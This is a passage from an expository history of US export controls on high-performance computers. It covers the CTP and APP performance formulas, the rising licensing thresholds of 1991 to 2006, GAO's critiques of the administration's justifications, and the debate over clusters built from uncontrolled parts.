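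Some of the errors predictably inflated the rating. Makers of ordinary microprocessors had added multimedia instructions, which handle several short numbers at once. Suppose a chip can do either one 64-bit operation per cycle or two 32-bit operations. Counting the 32-bit operations instead doubles $R$ and lowers $L$ to 2/3, so the rating rises by a third even though the chip is no faster at 64-bit arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimated that counting short operations overstated the scientific capability of such machines by up to a factor of two.

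Vector supercomputers, including several lines of Cray machines, have processors that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The rule was meant to single out these computers, which worried the government most, but the formula arguably understated their performance and so biased the rule toward catching commodity machines instead.

CTP had also become hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a processor's design, and even with those details, experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide. The bureau's *December 2003 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2004) added instructions for machines with "non-uniform memory access", in which a processor can reach some parts of the memory faster than others. A computer with 256 equal elements rates almost 50 percent higher if they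 are classified as all sharing memory than if they are classified as having separate memories and fast links.

### The replacements considered in 2000

The Commerce Department's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, made up of industry and government representatives, examined three alternatives. GAO collected more from laboratories and other experts. None of the committee's three alternatives would have addressed clusters, which buyers could assemble from uncontrolled computers.

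The simplest idea was to count processors. For example, only computers with eight or more might need a license for export to a Tier 3 country. Officials would not have had to change the limit each time chips became faster. But committee members thought a count would be no more accurate than MTOPS, and the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Officials would also have needed exceptions for unusual designs and for very powerful single processors.

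A second proposal came from Japan, which assessed the environmental effects of computers using a ratio of watts to MTOPS that took account of the size of the computer's box. The committee rejected this ratio for export control because two equally fast computers could have different ratios if their boxes, power supplies or disk drives differed. The ratio was also calculated from MTOPS, so it would have kept the errors of the measure it was supposed to replace.

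Linpack, a standard test program, was a more serious candidate. It times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations, so it measures actual work. Gordon Bell had asked for tests of this kind when CTP was new. The committee was concerned that the result changed with the operating system, and an exporter might not know which one the customer would use. Some industry representatives doubted that companies would agree on a benchmark, and said designers could work around whichever one the government chose. The committee recommended further study because Linpack might be more relevant for faster machines in the future.

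Other proposals would have tied the limit to the market. Under a plan from Sandia National Laboratory, the Commerce Department would regularly determine which American microprocessors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one such chip's speed. A company might also have to sell 100, 500 or more units of a new computer at home, and perhaps in close allies, before exporting it freely to countries of greater concern. Critics questioned whether the sales data would be reliable and whether the government could keep up. One official objected that the rule had no basis in national security. This seems the more basic problem, because a computer that sells widely can still be useful for designing weapons.

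Some experts preferred to require licenses for any machine fast enough to appear on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful installed computers that two universities had published twice a year since 1993. Officials could set the cutoff at the 500th rank or higher. The limit would rise automatically as the world's computers improved, and one or two new chips could not distort it. The list uses Linpack results, so the objections to Linpack apply to it too. It also depends on information reported by owners and manufacturers, which American officials did not collect independently.

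A Defense Department program was considering a measure based on how quickly data could move between a processor and main memory, which would have corrected one of the worst omissions in MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that it had not adopted formulas that included memory or interconnect speeds because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

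### Adjusted peak performance

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments assessed the government's computing requirements and ran benchmark tests. The United States and Japan then proposed a new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 40 countries that had taken over from CoCom in coordinating export controls. The members accepted it in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put it into effect on 24 April 2006.

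Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For processor $i$, let $F_i$ be the clock frequency and $FPO_i$ the number of such operations it can complete per cycle. Then

$$R_i = F_i \times FPO_i, \qquad APP = W_1R_1 + W_2R_2 + \dots + W_nR_n$$

The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers. The multimedia units in ordinary chips did not meet this definition.

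The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide works through several machines. The first two in this table use the same AMD Opteron processor at 2.6 GHz, which completes two operations per cycle:

| Computer | Processors counted | Theoretical peak (teraflops) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four-processor servers on Ethernet | 4, however many servers there are | 0.0208 | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | 21.3 | 6.39 |
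| Cray X1E, a vector machine | 1,024 | about 18 | 16.6 |

The XT3 has a higher peak than the X1E but less than half the X1E's rating. Adding a thousand servers to the cluster would not change its rating, because the rules do not add up the performance of computers joined by standard commercial networks. Cray designed the XT3's network specially, so every processor in the XT3 counts toward its rating.

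The two weights, 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others, were meant to reflect how efficiently each kind of machine ran real programs. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials chose 0.9 after analyzing applications and Linpack results. The 0.3 was a "rough approximation" of how other machines performed relative to vector computers over a representative range of applications. The new license limit was 0.75 WT, which meant a peak of 2.5 teraflops for a non-vector machine and 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine.

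APP removed the word-length adjustment, the declining discounts and the allowance for slow channels. Like CTP, it ignored memory speed. The weight for vector processors compensated for this indirectly by giving more credit to machines that tended to achieve more of their peak performance.

Converting the old limits showed that the two measures could rank computers differently. For each of the lesser limits in its rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security found a chip whose CTP matched the old figure, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS in one provision became 0.003 WT, which was higher than the 0.002 WT that replaced a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in another.

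### The President's justification

A law of November 1997 required the President to send Congress a report justifying any change in the limit for Tier 3 countries. The report had to cover three things: whether computers between the old and new limits were available from foreign countries, all potential military uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect American security. President Bush's administration sent its report in February 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report did not fully meet any of these requirements.

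On foreign availability, officials had compared a large amount of data but could not document why they had chosen 0.75 WT. They had relied partly on the TOP500, which the auditors considered unverified. Commerce replied that the list's organizers required entrants to submit to random checks of their Linpack results, and Defense said it had compared listed machines with its own test data on similar systems and found the results consistent. These replies reasonably support the list's general accuracy. But Defense could not show how many machines it had compared or whether any were in the countries of concern that the law addressed.

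The omissions on military use were more serious. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new rule, 28 of them would need neither a license nor conditions, even for China or Russia. The President's report did not mention this, or the 15 types of high-performance computer that officials knew would no longer need review. Defense called an exhaustive list of military applications impractical because there were too many and computing changed too fast. It added that computers lasted only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine too old for the American government might still help another country's military, and that the administration had not asked Congress to relax the requirement.

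The auditors objected to the choice of 0.75 as the threshold, not to the APP formula itself. They had recommended that a panel of experts study alternatives to MTOPS, and they credited Commerce with convening one in 2004. A more accurate formula would rank computers better, but to choose a threshold, officials would still need to know what a foreign laboratory could do with a machine at each performance level.

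### Rating a computer before anyone uses it

An exporter has to know a computer's rating before shipping it, but the computer's usefulness depends on what the buyer does afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide says that better compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) and careful tuning can sometimes double a computer's speed on an application. A customer can make those improvements years after the sale. Some manufacturers also sold machines with spare capacity that they could switch on later for a fee. The guide tells exporters to rate such a machine as shipped and recalculate if the manufacturer later increases its performance.

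Linpack would have captured some of the effects of software and memory, but the result would have varied with the customer's setup. APP avoided this by having the government do the testing. Officials measured how efficiently some existing machines ran and averaged the results into two weights, which exporters could apply to the figures on a machine's data sheet. But every non-vector supercomputer gets the same weight of 0.3, although the bureau noted that their efficiencies varied widely. If designers make a new kind of machine much more efficient, its rating does not reflect the improvement until governments agree on new weights.

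The choice of arithmetic has a similar effect. A computer that cannot handle 64-bit floating-point numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is at other work. That makes sense if the concern is simulating explosions or airflow, but less sense for codebreaking, one of the original reasons for the controls, because searching for a key relies mainly on whole-number and logical operations. CTP gave some credit for those operations.

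Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, see the American measures as a series of corrections to a flawed unit, the floating-point operation. CTP scaled the count by word length, APP counted only 64-bit arithmetic, and the current measure for AI chips scales by word length again. They propose instead to measure, in bits per second, how much information about a computation's inputs survives in its outputs. That would put different number formats on one scale without a new correction for each. However, they would rate hardware by the maximum over all possible inputs, so an exporter would still report a figure that a real program might never approach.

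## How mass-market computers overtook the thresholds

American officials spent more than a decade raising the CTP limit before governments replaced CTP with APP in 2006. The main control threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002. Officials usually justified an increase by saying that manufacturers were selling, or soon would be selling, too many computers above the existing limit for any government to track.

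### What makes a computer hard to control

This reasoning came largely from *Building on the Basics*, which treated controllability (the ability to track a machine at a tolerable cost) as a matter of degree and listed the qualities other than speed that affect it. The table applies them to three kinds of machine on sale in the mid-1990s.

| Factor | Cray vector supercomputer | Silicon Graphics Challenge server | Personal computer |
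|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large, often with liquid cooling and a special power supply | Needs no special room | Fits on a desk |
| Age and resale | New model every 2–4 years | New model every 1.5–2 years, with a used market soon after | New models even more often |
| Upgrading | Manufacturer's staff are usually involved | Owner can add processors, up to 36 | Owner can do it |
| Units in the field | Few | Several thousand | Millions |
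| Sales channel | Direct from the manufacturer | Largely through dealers and other third parties | Countless dealers |
| Entry price | Up to tens of millions of dollars | A few hundred thousand dollars or less | Low enough for a mass market |

The Cray was easy to control in nearly every respect, whereas the personal computer was extremely hard to control. The Cray's manufacturer delivered it, and the technicians who serviced it would notice if the owner had moved it or made it faster. But this supervision weakened as machines aged. One maker of high-end machines said that customers removed half its systems within four years, and a manufacturer could easily lose track of a machine after its first owner sold it.

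The Challenge, a Silicon Graphics server, was the difficult case because a customer could buy a small version below the limit, switch it off, add processor boards and restart it as a machine above the limit. Silicon Graphics was confident that it knew where nearly all of these servers were, but it would not know the speed of one upgraded this way. The customer's main obstacle was price, since a fully equipped machine could cost more than a million dollars.

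Many university and corporate departments could approve purchases of up to about half a million dollars themselves, so models within that limit had a much larger market.

An export control can be worth having even if some buyers evade it, because those buyers usually pay more, wait longer, risk detection and get no help from the manufacturer. Goodman and colleagues thought these drawbacks would do little to deter buyers of servers like the Challenge, which were fairly cheap and could run for years with almost no support.

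The export law's test is foreign availability, which, unlike these factors, depends on which country made the computer. A popular server made only by American companies has no foreign availability, but it may still be impossible to control. The Commerce Department therefore dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War concept. GAO replied that the department had told Congress in March 1998 that the key to effective controls was "setting control levels above foreign availability."

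### The thresholds and the machines behind them

When President Clinton took office in January 1993, the ordinary licensing limit of 12.5 MTOPS was low enough to cover personal computers with Intel's 486 chip, as Erik Wemple recalled in the Washington Monthly. More than a third of the $30 billion in American computer sales abroad in 1992 had been subject to licensing. By the summer of 1993, companies were preparing to mass-produce computers of about 200 MTOPS with new chips from Intel and Digital Equipment. These would exceed even the 195 MTOPS threshold that defined a supercomputer.

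When Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the supercomputer limit because the company was already building workstations above it. Wemple says the agencies raised the ordinary limit to 67 MTOPS in August, although HPC Select News still listed it as 12.5 in September. That month the White House announced an ordinary limit of 500 MTOPS, and in February 1994 the threshold for defining a supercomputer rose to 1,500 MTOPS.

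The table continues the series, using figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from GAO's reviews. The first two rows give the definition of a supercomputer, which applied to all buyers. From 1996, the figures are the limits above which a sale to a Tier 3 country needed a license. "Military buyers" includes those linked to weapons of mass destruction.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Machines or reasons behind the change |
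|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | New accord with Japan, replacing a list of models |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Workstations faster than 195 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Multiprocessor servers such as the Challenge |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | Intel servers with eight and four processors, expected in mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, after six months | Probably the next eight-processor Intel servers |
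| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Probably faster versions of the same servers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Clinton's view that no meaningful standard was left |
| January 2002 | 190,000, from March | 190,000, from March | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

In 1999 officials fitted the limits closely to particular products. GAO obtained Intel's performance estimates for a server chip, the 750 MHz Pentium III Xeon, which the company expected to sell by July 2000. One chip rated 1,750 MTOPS. Because of the discounts in the CTP formula, each additional chip added only 1,500. The ratings were therefore:

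- four processors: 1,750 + 3 × 1,500 = 6,250 MTOPS
- eight processors: 1,750 + 7 × 1,500 = 12,250 MTOPS

The new limits were 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. Defense and Commerce officials confirmed that they had based the civilian limit on an expected eight-processor machine. They set it about 50 MTOPS above the rating of that machine, which would not go on sale for another year. An eight-processor server with the 550 MHz version of the chip, on sale by October 1999, already exceeded the old civilian limit of 7,000 with a rating of 8,983.

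The two increases in 2000 fit the same pattern. Intel estimated that its next chip, code-named Willamette, would rate 2,667 MTOPS at 1,000 MHz and that a pair would rate 5,000. By the same arithmetic, eight would rate about 19,000, just below the civilian limit of 20,000 that Clinton announced in February. CTP rises in proportion to clock speed, so eight of these chips at 1,400 MHz would rate about 26,600, just below a limit of 28,000. This is an inference from Intel's figures, but it would explain why the administration needed two increases within seven months.

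The military limit had lagged behind the civilian one. The military limit announced in February 2000, 12,500 MTOPS, was just above the performance of the eight-processor Xeon server on which the administration had based the civilian limit the previous July. In August the administration gave both groups the same limit. GAO had told the Senate in February that, according to the 1995 Stanford study, some research and weapons-development applications at or above 20,000 MTOPS were important enough to control strictly. The August increase released computers in that range to military buyers as well as civilian ones.

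After that, the increases were much larger. In January 2001, days before leaving office, Clinton tripled the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. He said he supported ending the controls because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them, but the law required him to keep them. A year later, President Bush more than doubled the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The first APP limit, in 2006, was another large increase. A shared-memory server rated at 190,000 MTOPS had a peak of about a quarter of a teraflop at most. The new limit allowed that kind of server 2.5 teraflops, at least ten times as much.

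### Apple's G4 and Sony's PlayStation

Apple's Power Mac G4 became a popular example of a desktop computer that the government treated as a supercomputer, which was partly true. Its 400 MHz Motorola G4 processor was rated at 2,469 MTOPS in October 1999, when the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 countries was still 2,000. An exporter needed a license to sell a computer with that chip to the Chinese army and had to notify the Commerce Department before selling one to a Chinese civilian. No license was needed to ship one to Western Europe or Japan, which had no limit, or to Tier 2 countries, including most of South America, where the limit was 20,000 MTOPS.

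Like the G4, a single 700 MHz AMD Athlon chip, made for ordinary personal computers, exceeded the military limit, with a rating of 2,130 MTOPS. In January 2000 the limit rose to 6,500, well above both. The G4 was therefore controlled for only a few months, and only for certain destinations.

At a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing in May 2000, Senator Joseph Lieberman observed that children's PlayStations now had performance levels that had once defined a supercomputer (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). He was comparing Sony's console with an old definition, so his remark is not evidence that anyone needed an American license to export the console.

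### Congress demands reasons and a delay

The law of November 1997 gave Congress a way to slow the increases. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of planned sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. The President could raise that figure only by sending Congress a report justifying the increase and then waiting six months. The notification level matched the licensing limit for military buyers, and the administration raised the two together. It could raise the civilian limit immediately, so the civilian and military increases of July 1999 took effect at different times.

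The delay also gave officials a reason to rely on forecasts. Manufacturers replaced high-end workstations every 18 months to two years. If officials had waited for sales figures to prove that a machine was common, written their report and then waited another six months, the new limit might have been obsolete before it took effect. They avoided that problem by using manufacturers' predictions of how fast the next year's machines would be, but they had to trust those predictions.

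Some experts had long wanted to make the increases automatic. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not speak for the main panel, said that advances in computing had made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing the limits instead. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reported that the Defense Department refused to accept automatic indexing in 1999. John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, promised a review every six months. He said the goal was to stop relying on "ad hoc judgments" and to recognize that nobody could control chips that companies sold by the hundreds of thousands each month.

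The politics crossed party lines more than Wemple suggested in the Washington Monthly, where Republicans appear mainly as defenders of Cold War restrictions. In May 1999 the House Select Committee (1999), chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, described how the government had steadily relaxed the controls and alleged that China had taken advantage. But the computer industry had been lobbying for months to raise the limits, with support from Republicans. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, was among those who wrote to Clinton to demand a change. Cox and George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, also spoke of the need to help the industry. The administration had delayed the increase since the beginning of the year to avoid partisan attacks, and announced it about five weeks after Cox's report.

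By May 2000 the industry wanted Congress to shorten the six-month wait to 30 days. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the wait only delayed when computers of a given speed could be sold without a license, and did not hold up any individual sale. He also asked how short the review could get before it was no longer a review.

The industry also supported a more ambitious bill that would have made foreign availability and "mass-market status" grounds for ending controls on a product. A product would have mass-market status if companies made and sold it in large enough quantities, even if all of them were American. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, applied the bill's criteria to other controlled goods and concluded that they would end controls on the high-precision switches used to fire nuclear weapons and the special steel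 used in uranium centrifuges. He said even North Korean rocket motors would count as available abroad, because many countries were buying them.

Dan Hoydysh, by then co-chair of the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, answered that the bill let the President override such decisions. He also insisted that the industry wanted to export business servers with two, four or eight processors, not to end controls on supercomputers. By comparison, the French Atomic Energy Commission had just ordered a 2,500-processor machine, rated at about 5 million MTOPS, to simulate nuclear weapons.

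Hoydysh's comparison shows that the government could release business servers and still control machines more than a hundred times as fast. It does not answer Milhollin's main objection, that officials cannot judge from a product's popularity how much harm it could do. A rule based only on sales would release dangerous and harmless products on the same terms. The President's power to override the rule would help only if somebody had assessed the danger.

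Congress still had not renewed the general export control law when McLoughlin and Fergusson reviewed the policy in 2006, but it had shortened a waiting period to 60 days in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson connect this change to the rule for moving countries out of Tier 3, but it seems to have applied to the thresholds. The 2002 threshold increase took effect about two months after its announcement, while Latvia, which left Tier 3 under the same announcement, had to wait 180 days. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 law's rules on computers.

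### The dispute over "widely available" and "uncontrollable"

Clinton's report of July 1999, the first that the law required, acknowledged that the newly released computers had important military uses, including aircraft design, radar and submarine detection. It justified the increase by saying that such computers were too widely available for anyone to control. In its review that November, GAO found no definition of "widely available" or "uncontrollable" in the law, the regulations or the President's report. GAO agreed that computers were getting faster and more common, but without definitions it could not determine whether eight-processor machines had become uncontrollable.

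The auditors found several reasons to doubt it. Eight-processor Intel servers had gone on sale only that summer. The Defense Department said that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry study the department had used predicted sales in 2000 of about 550,000 servers that could take four processors and fewer than 200,000 that could take eight. Three of the largest sellers told GAO that customers could not buy another Pentium III and plug it in, because the company first had to modify the chip. The German and Japanese companies that the President's report named as competitors faced export controls similar to the American ones.

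Some of this evidence supports the administration. Even the most confident companies expected to lose track of a model after selling several thousand units, and sales approaching 200,000 would be far beyond that, even if the Defense Department had exaggerated. But customers needed the seller's help with upgrades, which weakens the administration's case because it gave the manufacturer a chance to notice when a customer was building a faster machine. The clear criteria GAO recommended would have shown how much weight officials gave to each factor.

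The Commerce Department answered that the terms required judgment, and said it would explore with Congress whether defining them would be useful. By May 2000, according to Harold Johnson of GAO, the department had defined controllability and included sales volume as a criterion. Johnson complained that officials were nevertheless setting limits based on expected sales, before any had taken place.

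GAO also found that the United States had helped create the supply that made control difficult. Exporters could ship many processors, and most of the other parts for four- and eight-processor computers, to civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries, who could then assemble the machines themselves. Most of the suppliers were American. The administration was right that limiting finished computers would achieve little under these conditions, but its own rules were partly responsible for them, and it did not show that tighter rules on parts would have failed.

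The administration also argued that controls on common computers would weaken the American lead. The armed forces depended on the computer industry, which needed exports to pay for research. Reinsch, the Commerce official, told Wemple that the Pentagon needed the high-tech industry more than the reverse. The Defense and Commerce Departments considered this dependence the most serious security question, and the President's 1999 report discussed it instead of how foreign armed forces might use the computers.

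Licensing had been a burden. Companies submitted 459 applications to export high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and only 125 in 1997, after the government raised the thresholds in January 1996. But GAO found no evidence in the President's report that the remaining licenses threatened the industry's lead. About 94 percent of the high-performance computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to countries outside Tiers 3 and 4. Wemple reported that American computer exports grew from $31 billion in 1993 to $49 billion in 1999, but acknowledged that neither side could say how much of the growth was due to looser controls.

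The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 was the clearest test of the administration's method, because the forecast behind it soon proved wrong. The industry coalition had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. According to GAO, company representatives told Defense officials that large numbers of servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in early 2002. They also said that China was the most important long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it unless the limit rose. The President's report named ten companies that would make the new servers.

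GAO contacted all ten companies. By May 2002 only Unisys was making a server with 32 Itanium processors. The others planned to introduce one in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful machines. A market research company found that none had shipped in the first three months of 2002. The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign availability. Its officials first told GAO that they had not done one because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials later said that the department lacked the resources.

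The risk to American sales was also small. In 2001 the department received only 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could now sell much faster machines without a license than their Japanese or German competitors. Hoydysh had complained in 2000 that American controls were much stricter than those of other countries, but by 2002 the American controls were looser.

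Officials again said little about the computers they were releasing from controls. Defense Department figures showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the department's computing needs. The President's report said such machines would be of little or no value to countries of concern that lacked the expertise to use them, but it did not discuss China and Russia, which had that expertise. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

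The Commerce Department said that its review had been thorough and that it had analyzed the world market and consulted the other agencies, but it did not give GAO any documents to confirm the analysis. The State Department conceded that the justification had several shortcomings but argued that they did not matter, because buyers could get the same computing power by linking smaller machines together. In October 2001, however, Defense Department analysts had found that linked computers did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance machine.

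## Clusters: supercomputers built from uncontrolled parts

In 2002 the State Department argued that buyers could link smaller machines together, an argument that was already several years old. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to work on one or more tasks. American limits applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could collect far more computing power than the limit without ordering a machine that needed a license.

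### How a cluster works

Each computer in a cluster has its own processors and memory. The owner connects the computers through network switches and installs software that lets programs on different machines send each other messages. The hardware that carries these messages is called the interconnect. A programmer divides the problem into pieces. In a weather forecast, for example, each computer might handle one block of the atmosphere. It calculates a few minutes of simulated weather, sends the values at the edges of its block to the computers handling the neighboring blocks, waits for theirs, and begins the next step.

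In August 2000, when the limit for Tier 3 countries rose to 28,000 MTOPS, the fastest mass-market chips were rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A buyer in a Tier 3 country could have ordered twenty computers of 3,500 MTOPS each without a license, because each had an eighth of the permitted speed. Their ratings would have added up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, but the rules counted computers on a local network separately.

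The sum of the ratings is usually a poor guide to what the cluster can do. Let $W$ be the hours a job takes on one of the computers, $s$ the share of the work that nobody can divide, $n$ the number of computers, and $c$ the hours they spend handing out tasks and exchanging results. In a simple model, the job takes

$$T = sW + \frac{(1-s)W}{n} + c$$

hours, and the cluster is worth $W/T$ computers. If a 100-hour job divides perfectly and needs no exchanges, twenty computers finish it in 5 hours and are worth twenty. If exchanges add 5 hours, the job takes 10 hours and the cluster is worth only ten computers, or 35,000 MTOPS. If a tenth of the work also has to run on a single machine, the job takes 19.5 hours. The same hardware is then worth about five computers, or 18,000 MTOPS, which is below the limit. GAO warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the size of the cluster for this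 reason.

Some jobs, such as trying every possible key to a code, need almost no exchanges between machines. At a March 2001 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Senator Robert Bennett described a plan by Juno Online Services, an internet provider, to run calculations on its subscribers' home computers while they displayed screen savers. Juno suggested that the computers of all its active free subscribers might together form the world's fastest supercomputer. Bennett worried that Saddam Hussein could use such a network without anyone shipping a computer to Iraq. Juno was only making a projection, and its network would have suited only jobs that divide into nearly independent pieces, but no limit on exported machines could have helped with those jobs.

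### The audit of December 2000

GAO concluded in its December 2000 report, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, that the controls could not stop countries of concern from reaching military levels of computing by building clusters, because the controls covered only individual machines. The Commerce Department's technical advisers had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000.

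The auditors included photographs of two clusters, Grendel at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a Tier 3 country. The photographs show that universities and research institutes could build clusters, but not that either machine came near 70,000 MTOPS. A third example, more directly relevant to weapons, was another Indian facility that was advertising a design that joined workstations with commercial interconnects. The facility was already on the Entity List, the American list of foreign organizations to which exports need a special license.

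Livermore's analysts explained why clusters had become so much easier to build than three years earlier:

- **Performance and cost:** A cluster of ordinary parts performed up to about a third as well as the best integrated parallel computers, whose manufacturers designed the processors and links to work together. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.
- **Software:** The system software that made the separate computers work as one was widely available.
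- **Programming:** Writing programs for a cluster was no different from writing them for most commercial parallel machines, and universities around the world taught the necessary methods.
- **Support:** Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between disks and archives by hand. American laboratories paid vendors to handle this, but India and China had plenty of skilled, inexpensive labor.

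Turning $100,000 worth of computers into a cluster would cost another $10,000 to $30,000. The analysts thought it inconsistent to require licenses for single machines at speeds that clusters already exceeded, and wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

The performance estimate also suggests a less drastic conclusion, that clusters had made the limit useless for some kinds of work but not for others. If the cluster's theoretical rating was 70,000 MTOPS, and it did a third of the work of an integrated machine with the same rating, it was equivalent to an integrated machine of about 23,000 MTOPS, which is below the limit of 28,000. The calculation is rough because the fraction varied from problem to problem, and one third was the upper end of Livermore's estimate.

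President Clinton's two reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clusters but did not mention that clusters already exceeded the new limits. GAO argued that including this fact would have shown that the controls were ineffective. A classified government study had already warned in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously impair the controls by the turn of the century.

### Problems that clusters handled badly

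In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman and colleagues did not use clusters to set the lower bound for their threshold. They gave clusters minimal attention, though they expected clusters to remain a problem for export controls. They recommended a separate study because networked computers could not easily be classified by a single figure like CTP.

The networks of the time were slow compared with the links inside an integrated machine, so clusters were poor at weather forecasting and at modeling shallow coastal water, where neighboring regions affect each other at every step. They also did badly with sparse matrices, which represent large systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. In these problems, processors do little arithmetic on each number they receive, so they spend much of their time waiting for data.

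In 2000, members of the Commerce Department's advisory committee and a Defense Department official told GAO that clusters might still not be practical for problems that programmers could not split up, or for battlefield operations that needed quick answers. Clinton acknowledged in his August report that a small number of applications still required traditional machines, but he did not identify them. This was a serious omission because those applications were the best remaining reason to keep a threshold.

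Jeffrey Phillips, a GAO analyst, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that 70,000 MTOPS was the most anyone had achieved with mass-market parts. Some clusters were considerably faster, but they sometimes used export-controlled or proprietary components.

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to assemble clusters, but that operating them took more skill. A Defense technical report supporting Clinton's proposal to drop hardware controls went further, concluding that Tier 3 countries had the expertise to build clusters of any performance level. Westin (2001), in *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, GAO's prepared statement for the March hearing, said that Defense officials could not provide evidence for this. Computer experts told GAO that a cluster's performance depended on the application, which the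 Defense report had ignored.

The Defense Department was divided. According to GAO, the offices responsible for science and for technology security policy believed in 2002 that countries of concern could build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought these countries still faced significant obstacles. The Defense analysts who had found clusters inferior in October 2001 concluded that foreign clusters did not justify releasing every class of high-performance computer from export controls.

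The State Department considered clusters adequate for the vast majority of applications and pointed out that nuclear weapons design did not need instant results. Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving from central mainframes to networks of generally available workstations. The department also said that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing software for clusters.

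Commerce went further and cited GAO's December 2000 conclusion against it. GAO answered that clusters were slower than integrated machines and difficult to run, and that the higher limit let countries avoid these drawbacks by buying integrated machines. The two positions are compatible, since a control can still delay buyers and cost them money after they find a way around it. But the government had not worked out how much that delay mattered for each military application.

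Despite the weaknesses of clusters and the US limit on finished computers, China took first place on the TOP500 list in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, built by its National University of Defense Technology. The machine's computing power came mainly from 14,336 Intel Xeon processors and 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors, all commercial products of American companies. Its theoretical peak was about 4,700 teraflops, nearly 1,900 times the 2.5 teraflops at which the 2006 rules began to require a license for an ordinary non-vector machine.

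But Tianhe-1A differed from the clusters that officials had discussed in 2000, because its designers replaced the weakest part, the ordinary network, with a fast interconnect of their own. The ranking also relied on Linpack, whose dense equations give processors a lot of arithmetic to do for each number they exchange. Tianhe-1A achieved about 2,570 teraflops on that test, or 55 percent of its peak, but this result is a poor guide to its performance on sparse matrices. The doubts about commodity networks may have been correct, but the limits of those networks did not protect the American lead for long once a determined government could design a better network itself.

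### The proposed remedies

GAO collected proposals for repairing the controls but did not test whether they would work. The most direct proposal was to control the switches and interface cards that join computers together. Government officials and industry representatives told GAO that this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because manufacturers around the world already sold fast networking equipment fairly cheaply. It could work only if all the suppliers were in the United States or in countries bound to enforce the same policy. Companies thought some of the most advanced equipment could be controlled because it was proprietary and customers depended on the vendor's support. Tianhe-1A suggests that controlling even this equipment would, at most, have delayed foreign supercomputers.

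McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a related idea of judging each country by the quality of its networks. A country without good connections could make only limited use of imported computers, so the United States could sell to it more freely. They observe that such a country might improve its networks after it had the computers.

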